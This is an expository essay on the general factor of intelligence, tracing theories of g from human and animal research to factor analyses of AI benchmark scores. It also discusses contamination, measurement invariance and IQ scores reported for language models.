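Spearman suggested that people differ in a kind of mental energy that powers all their thinking. Later candidates for the cause of g include mental speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. There is plenty of evidence that these matter, but van der Maas and colleagues point out that none is generally accepted as the sole cause.

Genetic research gives the idea some support. James Lee and Christopher Chabris describe one study in a commentary on *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review of research on animals and humans. The study estimated a genetic correlation of 0.74 between g and a mathematics test, meaning that many of the same genetic differences affect both. This makes it unlikely that the correlation is an artefact of testing. But it doesn't show that the genes act through a single mental resource,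 and Lee and Chabris note that a genetic correlation can also arise because one trait influences the other.

If a common cause explains the general factor in humans, machines will have a general factor only if they too differ in some resource that helps with everything. Computing power might be such a resource for systems that use it on every task, but not for a product that combines a chess program with a separate translation program, because speeding up the chess program wouldn't improve the translations.

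### Many small processes

Godfrey Thomson's alternative was that each test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated mental processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are only six processes, *a* to *f*, in which people vary equally and independently. A person's score on each test is the sum of three of them:

| Test | Processes |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | *a*, *b*, *c* |
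| Number series | *a*, *d*, *e* |
| Mental rotation | *b*, *d*, *f* |
| Digit memory | *c*, *e*, *f* |

Any two tests share exactly one of their three processes, so all six correlations are 1/3. Spearman's check compares the products of pairs of correlations. All three products are 1/9 here, so a single factor fits perfectly, and each test has a loading of √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 on it. By Spearman's method, these tests have a g, although no process contributes to more than two of them.

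Suppose Eva and Finn are average in most of these processes, but Eva is one point above average in *a* and *f*, and Finn in *b* and *e*. Each scores one point above average on all four tests. They have the same profile and the same standing on g, even though they share no strengths.

Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's theory. First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, although under the theory they should sample few processes. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Third, brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas overlapping samples should spread the harm. But the overlap can be partial, as in Willingham's example of an injury that harms mathematical reasoning and spares spatial reasoning.

 

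The cognitive scientist Franck Ramus, in another commentary on Burkart and colleagues, extends Thomson's reasoning from tests down to genes. A gene that is active in the brain usually affects several brain properties, each of those affects several mental functions, and each function affects several test scores. Ramus concludes that a positive manifold can arise even in a mind made entirely of specialised parts. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch make a similar point about harmful mutations. Random changes to a complex system usually make it worse, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to lower them all. For this reason, they expect a g in most animal species, whether or not the species has any general-purpose intelligence.

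Machines don't inherit mutations, though a fault such as corrupted training data could also lower many skills at once. Under Thomson's theory, the correlations between a machine's skills depend on how much its tasks overlap. A single network that reuses the same internal parts for translation, arithmetic and planning should show positive correlations between those skills across different versions of the network, while a bundle of separate programs should show hardly any.

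### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues use lakes to explain their theory, *mutualism*. Suppose lakes with cleaner water also have more kinds of fish and plants. Biologists could explain this without a hidden "lake quality", because clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on. Mental abilities may help each other in the same way as a child develops. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient.

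The theory describes the growth of each ability with an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, and the left side is how fast it is growing. The first term on the right is the ability's growth on its own, at a pace set by $a_i$, which levels off as the ability approaches its limit $K_i$. The second term adds the help it gets from all the other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when the right side reaches zero, which happens at

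$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

So each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limit for each ability independently, so a person's limit for one ability gave no information about the others. When the abilities didn't help each other, the correlations between them were close to zero. When every ability helped every other, with each $M_{ij}$ set to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the scores well.

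The equation shows where this factor comes from. With these numbers, the final level of each ability works out as

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,S}{1.05}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the person's 16 limits. Every ability contains the same share of $S$, so $S$ behaves like a general factor, but it is only a total of unrelated quantities. One person may have a high total because of excellent memory and another because of excellent language.

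In a further simulation, the abilities didn't help each other but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if they had a common cause. The resulting scores looked almost the same, so adult test scores can't show which explanation is right. Development offers better evidence, and mutualism fits the well-known finding that test performance in the first three years of life has essentially no correlation with performance at 18. Early scores also predict little in the simulations, because they depend mostly on where each ability starts and how fast it grows, neither of which affects its final level.

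The same equation can produce different structures. When abilities strengthened one another strongly within four groups (0.08) and weakly between groups (0.02), the result was four broad abilities under a g. Weakening the links between groups makes the broad abilities more independent, and removing those links would leave several separate intelligences and no g, much as Gardner describes. His theory may therefore describe a possible mind even if it is wrong about people.

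Whether a machine has a general factor would depend on these links between skills. The link between programming and mathematics is positive if learning to program also makes a system better at mathematics, and negative if the two skills compete for the system's limited capacity, as Goldfeder and colleagues warn can happen. A few negative links wouldn't matter much, since the simulations still gave mostly positive correlations when about a fifth of the links were negative. But if engineers build each skill separately and combine them afterwards, the skills can't help each other develop.

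### Shared control of attention

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published *process overlap theory* in 2016 and summarise it in their commentary on Burkart and colleagues. Like Thomson, they think that test scores correlate because the tests use overlapping processes, but they are more specific about which ones. Many different test questions require people to control their attention and keep information in mind, whereas knowledge of words or skill with shapes matters only for certain kinds. Someone who loses track of a question will probably get it wrong, whether it is about words or shapes. In support, Kovacs and Conway cite findings that reasoning about new problems shares nearly half its variance with working memory.

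On this theory, g results from the correlations rather than causing them. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from measures such as income and education. A pay rise improves a family's status, but it would be odd to say the improved status caused the pay rise.

A machine may not have the same weak points as a human. A computer can easily store a long list of digits, so differences in short-term storage might explain little of why some computers perform better than others. If machines have some other limit that affects many tasks, they could have a general factor, but it would reflect that limit and not human attention. Kovacs and Conway expect the make-up of the general factor to vary between animal species for similar reasons.

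### Can animals be put in order?

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly uses animals as evidence about minds in general. He challenges anyone who believes in a single dimension of intelligence to rank eight animals, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. He says there is no scientific evidence that such a dimension exists, and that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. He also compares the ladder of intelligence to the discredited ladder of evolution, because every living species has been evolving for equally long. That comparison gives his argument little support, because species that have been evolving for equally long can still be ranked on a single trait, as cheetahs and tortoises can be on speed.

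Burkart and colleagues review two kinds of evidence. Some researchers give several tasks to many animals of one species and look for a general factor. Others compare species to see whether those that do well at one thing also do well at others. Burkart and colleagues call a general factor within a species g and one across species G.

The best evidence for g in animals comes from mice. A general factor usually explains 30–40% of the variation in their performance on tasks such as navigating mazes, telling smells apart and learning to avoid danger. This factor also correlates with how well the mice ignore distractions. The results for chimpanzees conflict. One study of 99 chimpanzees found g, but an earlier analysis of 106 found two factors and no g. That analysis found no g in two-year-old children either, so it isn't strong evidence of a difference between chimpanzees and people.

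Comparisons between primate species are more of a problem for Kelly. One analysis combined results from nine kinds of laboratory task for 24 groups of primates, and found that a single dimension correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings. Great apes ranked above all the others. A second analysis used reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception and getting at hidden food in 62 species. A single factor explained 65% of the variance and correlated with the dimension from the laboratory tasks.

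Several commentators doubt that these factors measure intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. They point out that observers watch more animals in species that live in large groups and so see more of every behaviour, which alone would make the counts correlate. The laboratory tasks avoid this problem, but good eyesight and nimble hands help with many of them, and Charles Locurto warns that a species may do badly because the task doesn't suit its senses or because it isn't motivated. For instance, male marmosets and tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, seemed worse than females at solving problems until researchers allowed for how much attention the animals paid to the task.

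The evidence for a general factor is also weaker when researchers analyse individuals from several species together. Researchers found no general factor in a study of 23 great apes or in one of 99 primates from seven species. Burkart and colleagues suggest this is because individual scores are too noisy and the species were too similar, which is plausible but untested.

Primates can probably be ranked roughly on the tasks researchers have tried, but nobody has shown that this ranking extends to Kelly's eight animals, only one of which is a primate. Ludwig Huber notes that rodents and primates together make up only about 2% of vertebrate species, and an octopus isn't a vertebrate. Kelly is right that there is no established scale for his list, but he goes too far if he means that animal abilities in general vary independently. The squirrel's memory for acorns is an exception, but Burkart and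 colleagues accept that animals have specialised abilities alongside any general one.

### Gardner and Sternberg on animals

In his commentary, Gardner suggests comparing species by their stronger and weaker intelligences, "rather than their having more or less of g". Bats would get credit for navigating by echoes, and birds for song. This would describe each animal more fully, but it doesn't explain why primate species that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Gardner also concedes that we don't know how far musical ability correlates with social ability, because there are no comparable tests for the intelligences that schools neglect. If he is right, we also don't know whether the two abilities are independent.

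Sternberg objects that the tests measure animals by human standards. He would look instead at how well they find food, make shelter and avoid predators, and he suggests that a test of humans written by animals might identify which of us aren't intent on destroying their habitats. His objection has some force against laboratory puzzles but less against the study of 62 species, which counted things that animals do for themselves, such as using tools and extracting food, and found that these are correlated too.

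### From animals to machines

A general factor within a species (g) and one between species (G) can have different causes. Arden and Zietsch note that harmful mutations could explain why some mice do better than other mice, but not why apes do better than lemurs. AI systems with different designs are in this respect more like different species than like different people, so the human g is an especially poor guide to how their abilities will vary.

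The animal evidence isn't a direct guide to machines either. Ramus attributes G to species being built from the same genes, which affect many abilities at once when they change. Machines have no such genes, and their designers can choose which parts different tasks share.

Kay Holekamp, who studies animal behaviour, and Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist, argue that generality depends on what the environment rewards, and that unpredictable surroundings favour animals that can learn many things. Octopuses are clever although most live alone, have short lives and can't learn from each other. In 2017, most programs that evolved simulated creatures produced specialists with a few skills, but one rewarded its creatures for showing as many different behaviours as possible and produced explorers that picked up new skills while keeping their old ones. Whether a machine's abilities develop together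 or separately may therefore depend largely on what its makers train it to do.

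## Whether AI systems' scores share a general factor

Researchers have found a general factor in nearly every collection of AI systems examined since 2023. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and the correlations are usually higher than those between people's test scores. This is partly because researchers often mix very weak models with very strong ones, which produces a general factor almost regardless of how the models' abilities are related.

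### Models in place of people

The method is much the same as in psychology, with models in place of people and *benchmarks* (fixed sets of problems with scored answers) in place of mental tests. A researcher makes a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, calculates the correlations between columns, and looks for factors.

Many AI researchers use principal components analysis, the shortcut that Major criticises for overstating g. The *first component* is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of their variance as possible. If there are $k$ benchmarks and every pair correlates at $r$, its share of the variance is

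$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance in scores, while factor analysis would attribute 50% to a general factor. With ten uncorrelated benchmarks, the first component explains 10%. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variance in cognitive test scores.

### The studies of 2023 and 2024

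In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks, such as summarising news articles, solving arithmetic problems and predicting the next piece of a text. Correlations between task scores were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Burnell and colleagues concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic", because three factors described the scores best: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Together these explained 82% of the variance.

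The three factors also correlated with one another, so there could be a general factor above them, as there was above Thurstone's primary abilities. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning correlated at 0.22 with language modelling. Spearman's arithmetic gives loadings on the general factor of √(0.51 × 0.43 ÷ 0.22) ≈ 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. But 29 models are too few for much confidence in these numbers. The correlation of 0.22 had a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.53, and the three-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70.

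Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), used a much larger sample of 591 models and chose 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading, and mathematical knowledge. The correlations between the tests were all positive, averaging 0.73. The hierarchical model they had planned, with four broad abilities under a general one, didn't work. A bifactor model did, with a general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading. The tests' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 and averaged 0.81, and the factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

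Ilić and Gignac consider two possible reasons why this factor is stronger than the human one. The first is that their scores contain little random error, because the tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and a model doesn't get tired or lose concentration. The average correlation among their six shortest tests was lower, at 0.63, but still above the human figure. The second is that they had no tests of spatial ability, memory span or speed, and a narrow set of tests tends to produce higher correlations. However, the verbal parts of a standard IQ test, which are also similar to one another, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

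*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks to predict how well future models will perform. The first principal component of these scores explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks. A second component, which emphasised mathematics and programming, and a third, mainly for programming, brought the total to about 97%. A similar pattern appears in Danish, where *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports a first component that explains 75% of the variance across eight kinds of task.

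### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this pattern to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale and a slope $a_b$. The model's expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

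A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points higher should get 73%. This lets Epoch compare an old model with a new one even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on the method. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that equal steps on the index needn't be equal increases in capability.

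The evidence for a single dimension is that the formula predicts the real scores well. The index's existence doesn't show that there is one, because the formula assumes it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a separate analysis of the index's data, from 39 benchmarks, in which the first component explained about half of the variance and every benchmark had a positive weight. That share is lower than in most other studies and close to the human figure, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied, including watching videos, playing a factory-building game and operating a computer. The true share could be lower still, because Epoch filled in missing scores from models with similar results, which assumes some of the consistency that the analysis is meant to detect.

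The second component was on the border of statistical significance but was easy to interpret. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model works as an *agent*, taking many steps on its own, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". These models are now old, but the result shows that a developer's priorities can affect a model's profile even when one factor dominates.

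### The studies of 2026

More recent studies have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested the pattern more strictly by hiding some of the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and predicting them from the rest. Predictions were most accurate when they used two dimensions. The first orders models by overall capability, and the second separates benchmarks by subject.

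The factor also appears in tests of agents. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared agents on 54 benchmarks. When eight models used the same harness, the first component explained 74% of the variance. Across all 16 combinations of model and harness, the first component explained 67%, and a second, which reflected the harness, explained 10%. An agent's profile therefore depends partly on software outside the model, and research on people has no clear counterpart to this.

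### Why a mixed sample inflates the factor

In a group of people aged from four to forty, vocabulary correlates strongly with shoe size because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but many studies of AI pool models released over several years.

A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that ten benchmarks measure completely unrelated abilities. Among models released in the same year, a high score on one benchmark gives no clue to the score on another, and the standard deviation is 10 points. Developers improve everything at once, so the average on every benchmark rises from 30 to 50 to 70 over three years. A sample with equal numbers of models from each year has two sources of variance. The differences between the yearly averages contribute 267 (the average of 400, 0 and 400), and the differences within each year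 contribute 100. Only the first source is common to all the benchmarks, so any two of them correlate at

$$\frac{267}{267 + 100} = 0.73$$

The first component then accounts for about 75% of the variance, as much as in many of the real studies, even though the ten abilities are unrelated within any year.

The general factor remains when researchers control for models' release dates. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release dates explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. After he removed this trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, and the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. So models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark tended to do so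 on the others.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. But the later group had only four models, and with so few, even random scores would on average produce a first component that explains more than half the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm the change.

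His other evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark scores. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. This is mostly a result of the subtraction. If a component weights five benchmarks about equally, removing it makes each model's remaining scores roughly cancel out, so the average correlation will be about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25 whatever the models are like. The exceptions are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlated at 0.59 with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic at 0.53 with programming. There may therefore be group factors below the general one, as there are in people.

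The evidence is less clear for the best models alone. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component explained 79% of the variance among recent frontier models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reports more varied results from three leaderboards. It estimates the effective number of dimensions in the scores, which is 1 if a single component explains all the variance and equals the number of benchmarks if all the components are equally large. For frontier models it was between 2.9 and 4.8, whereas the figures in *One Capability or Many?* imply no more than about 1.6. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes similar disagreements between earlier studies to their choice of models and tests. Researchers would need to agree on a representative sample of models and tests before a single percentage could describe the strength of the general factor in AI.

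### Copies and close relatives

Many models are also altered versions of other models, so their scores are not independent. Suppose a sample contains 500 slightly different copies of one model and 500 of another. It has a thousand rows but effectively only two independent cases. If the first model is better at both algebra and law, the two subjects will correlate at nearly +1 across the sample. If each model is better at one subject, the correlation will be nearly −1. Either result would look extremely certain, but it would depend on a comparison between just two models.

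To address this problem, Ilić and Gignac filtered an initial set of 3,862 models from a public repository. They removed nearly identical models and some that were no longer on the site, which left 2,415. They then removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which left 591. The results were much the same in the larger and smaller samples. This is reassuring, but two models with quite different names can still be derived from the same earlier model.

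A better method might be to compare what the models do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses models' outputs to estimate how differently they generate answers, and finds that more similar models tend to fail together. In a comparison of 30 models, this held even after accounting for their estimated ancestry. Models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they seem.

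### What could produce the factor

**Size and computing power** are obvious candidates for a common cause. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, which share a design and training recipe, a model's score on the first component follows a simple rule:

$$S \approx \theta \log_{10} C + \nu$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, and $\theta$ and $\nu$ are constants for the family. Each tenfold increase in computation adds $\theta$ to the score. The rule accounted for more than 90% of the variation within families. Computation isn't the only cause of differences in capability, because families differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of it.

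Size explains less across different model families. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which leaves about 70% of the variance in that factor unexplained. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 kinds of reasoning and language puzzle, which fell to 0.48 after removing the effect of size.

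Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for the systems' size, because it split into several smaller factors in a statistical model that controlled for size. But it also split in a version that rescaled the scores without controlling for size. The choice of scale can therefore make a general factor look stronger or weaker, much as Thurstone's method once hid g.

Training data could also make scores rise together. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more from this text will answer more questions correctly in many subjects. Some models' training data may also include the benchmark questions. Training a model on the answers to popular benchmarks will raise its scores on all of them, and this will look like general ability.

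Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This fits the warning by Goldfeder and colleagues that skills can compete, although language modelling here means predicting ordinary text, which matters little to someone who wants an answer.

**Developers' choices** could also explain a general factor. Epoch describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

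The contingent world is much like the worked example with ten unrelated abilities. A machine that overtook people at everything would be more expensive to build there, because progress on one ability wouldn't bring progress on the rest.

### Intelligence or achievement

Psychologists distinguish intelligence from achievement, and Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, apply the distinction to machines. They define intelligence as the greatest capacity to reach *novel* goals, through perception and thought in a human or through computation in a machine. A person who solves a new kind of puzzle without preparation has shown intelligence. Achievement is success at something one has studied, such as passing a law exam after three years of law school.

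Gignac and Szodorai use memory for digits to illustrate the difference between achievement and intelligence. An adult can typically repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After around 250 hours of practice, two students could repeat 68 and 82. Those gains don't show that their intelligence rose tenfold, and in another study, training people to remember digits didn't even help them remember letters. Gignac and Szodorai point out that developers often train AI systems on the same kinds of problem later used to test them. They concluded in early 2024 that there was more evidence of artificial achievement than of artificial intelligence.

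That was a judgment about the systems of the time, and it can change. If a machine solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it can't have found the answer in its training data. The distinction between achievement and intelligence also matters less for the pluralist objection than it seems to. A system that had learned every profession by study would have achievement and not intelligence in this sense, but it would still outperform the people in those professions and would struggle only with really new problems.

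Gignac and Szodorai also object to using "AGI" to mean a machine at roughly the human level. In psychology, general intelligence isn't a level of ability, since people of low, average and high ability all belong to populations in which test scores correlate. They therefore define AGI as the variance that AI systems' scores share across a wide range of tasks, including verbal and spatial ones. They found tentative evidence for this shared variance in Burnell and colleagues' results and in Ilić's earlier analysis of 1,232 models, but thought "artificial general achievement" might be a better name for it.

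This definition makes research on people and machines easier to compare, but evidence for AGI in this sense is no evidence that machines have reached or passed the human level. A group of weak chatbots could have AGI if their scores correlated, while a single machine that beat every human at everything couldn't be shown to have it without other machines to compare it with.

With machines, researchers can investigate the causes of a general factor in a way they can't with people. Gignac and Szodorai suggest varying the processing speed of AI systems and seeing whether the correlations between their abilities change. Researchers could do the same with size or training data to find out whether the deep or the contingent explanation is more accurate.

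### How a strong factor can coexist with large gaps

A general factor in models describes how they compare with each other, not how they compare with people. These invented scores make the difference clear:

| | Chess puzzles | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Model from 2024 | 80 | 10 |
| Model from 2025 | 90 | 15 |
| Model from 2026 | 100 | 20 |
| Average person | 40 | 95 |

Among the three models, chess and laundry scores correlate perfectly, and one component explains all of the variance. Yet every model is far better than the average person at chess and far worse at laundry. Factor analysis doesn't show this gap because it measures each score relative to the models' average on that test. The models Ilić and Gignac tested averaged 74% on one language test and 18% on a set of arithmetic problems, and the difference had no effect on the general factor.

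A model's standing relative to other models also varies from test to test. If two tests correlate at 0.73 and we put the models' scores on an IQ-style scale, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of about 11 points. For two human abilities that correlate at 0.49, the figure was about 15. So about one model in six would score more than 15 points higher on one test than on the other, compared with about one person in three.

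*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found a second dimension, unrelated to overall capability, that separates models by subject. Absolute scores also vary between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. By July 2026 the best model scored 56% on it, although models had come close to full marks on many older benchmarks. Few people could rebuild such a program in that time either, so the result doesn't show that people are better than AI at long programming projects. To say that a machine is worse than people at something, we need scores from people on the same task, and the task has to measure the same ability in both.

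These findings support the pluralists' claim that AI systems have uneven profiles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence", in which the same machine has superhuman and subhuman abilities, is compatible with a first component that explains 75% of the variance. The findings are evidence against the stronger claim that a machine's success on one kind of task does little to predict its success on others, at least for the tasks that researchers have tried, most of which involve text or code.

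The findings also bear on Kelly's forecast that no one entity will do everything we do better. That forecast is about whether newer systems will keep improving across the board, so it makes sense to leave the effect of release date in the data. So far, newer systems have mostly improved on many benchmarks at once, which is evidence against the claim that improving one of a machine's abilities usually weakens another. Epoch AI expects this to continue even in the contingent world, but only as long as developers can obtain suitable training data and pay for the computing power to use it.

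## Whether tests made for humans measure the same thing in AI systems

Suppose a girl who has just arrived from Finland takes an arithmetic test made up of word problems in English. She may be the best in her class at arithmetic and still get the lowest mark because she can't read the questions. The test mostly measures her English, even though it measures arithmetic in her classmates.

A test has *construct validity* if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. As the Finnish girl shows, a test can be valid for one group and not for another. To compare two groups, we also need *measurement invariance*, which means that scores reflect the same ability in the same way in both. Without it, even a very high or very low score on a mental test doesn't show whether a machine's ability is above or below that of humans.

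### What equal ability should imply

For average scores, the condition is

$$E[X \mid a, g] = E[X \mid a]$$

where $X$ is the test score, $a$ is the ability and $g$ is the group. Once we know how able someone is, learning which group they belong to shouldn't change the score we expect. The full definition, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give it, also requires the spread of scores at each level of ability to be the same.

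Sühr and colleagues use a simple model of a test score:

$$X = \alpha + \lambda a + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the expected score when ability $a$ is zero, $\lambda$ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, including luck. Expected scores are comparable only if $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are the same in both groups. Researchers can check this by estimating the two numbers separately in each group, but that requires a representative sample of models, and they have yet to agree on what counts as one.

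### Digits in mind and digits in view

Tests of memory for digits, for example, do not measure the same thing in people and language models. A person hears the digits once and must hold them in mind to repeat them. A language model still has the whole list in its input when it answers, so it only needs to copy it.

Suppose people repeat 7 + 1.5$a$ digits on average, where $a$ is their ability to hold information in mind without seeing it, in standard deviations above the human average. (The 1.5 is invented.) A model that copies perfectly will repeat all 50 digits of a 50-digit list whatever its $a$ is, so its intercept $\alpha$ is 50 and its slope $\lambda$ is zero. Because $\lambda$ is zero, the score contains no information about the ability. It shows that the model copies accurately, which is useful to know but isn't what the test is for.

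In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six fairly small models to repeat lists of digits. All six could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, but most could manage only 11 to 20 backwards, whereas people drop from about seven digits forwards to five backwards.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 publicly downloadable models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. The models correctly repeated lists of nine digits 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But they correctly reversed lists of three digits only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. We can safely assume that a person who can repeat nine digits can also reverse three, but these results don't support the same assumption about the models.

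In another task, people study the same word list five times. They typically recall about one and a half more words after each round, and psychologists use the increase to measure learning. The models' recall fell slightly from round to round. The list stayed in their input throughout, so they had nothing to learn, and their result isn't evidence of a learning disability.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tried to build a memory test that a model couldn't pass by copying. They asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was, say, 4. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, starting a new conversation each time. If a model has really settled on a number before the question, only one of the ten possible questions has "yes" as its true answer, so the chances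 of a "yes" must add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to "is it } i\text{?"}) = 1$$

For seven of the models the total was 0, because they never said yes to any number. That is strong evidence that they weren't answering honestly about a number they had in mind. A total close to 1 is weaker evidence that a model was, since a model that picks no number and says yes to one question in ten at random would get the same result.

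Huang and colleagues conclude that these models have no working memory of the human kind, but another of their experiments makes this less clear. The researchers had a model secretly choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 145. A lack of hidden memory can't explain those failures, because the model no longer had anything to remember.

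In a third experiment, models had to shuffle and discard numbers that they had supposedly chosen in secret. Most failed when they had to answer directly, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, succeeded in all 150 trials. Huang and colleagues call this a bypass, like using a calculator in an arithmetic exam. That description is fair when testing whether a machine has humanlike memory, but its written reasoning should count when testing what it can do, just as an accountant's notes would.

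### IQ scores for machines

IQ tests are the most widely reported of the tests made for humans that are given to AI. The website TrackingAI gives models an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, and a private test of its own. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, the OpenAI model o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one. About one person in 120 scores 136 or higher, while about one in seven scores 116 or higher.

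One likely reason for the gap is that the public puzzles, or discussions of them, were in the model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. The private test may also be harder. The problem of contamination is older than language models. The AI researcher François Chollet warned in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers who can see a human intelligence test can solve the puzzles themselves and write the solution into a program, which then gets a high score through the developers' reasoning.

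Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reported a tie at 145 between Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and a version of GPT-5.4 Pro that takes the puzzles as images, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models. The rise probably reflects some real improvement at this kind of puzzle, not just contamination, because Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, found a pronounced upward trend on both public and offline tests.

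The number is still misleading, because an IQ is a person's standing among others of the same age and a model has no age group. We can say that o3 solved as many puzzles as a person with an IQ of 136. But what makes a person's IQ informative is that it helps predict how they will do at other things. If a puzzle test correlates at 0.49 with some other ability, as two broad abilities might, then people who score 136 on the puzzles will average about

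$$100 + 0.49 \times (136 - 100) \approx 118$$

on the other ability. The 0.49 comes from differences between people, so this calculation tells us nothing about o3. Correlations between models would only place o3 relative to other models.

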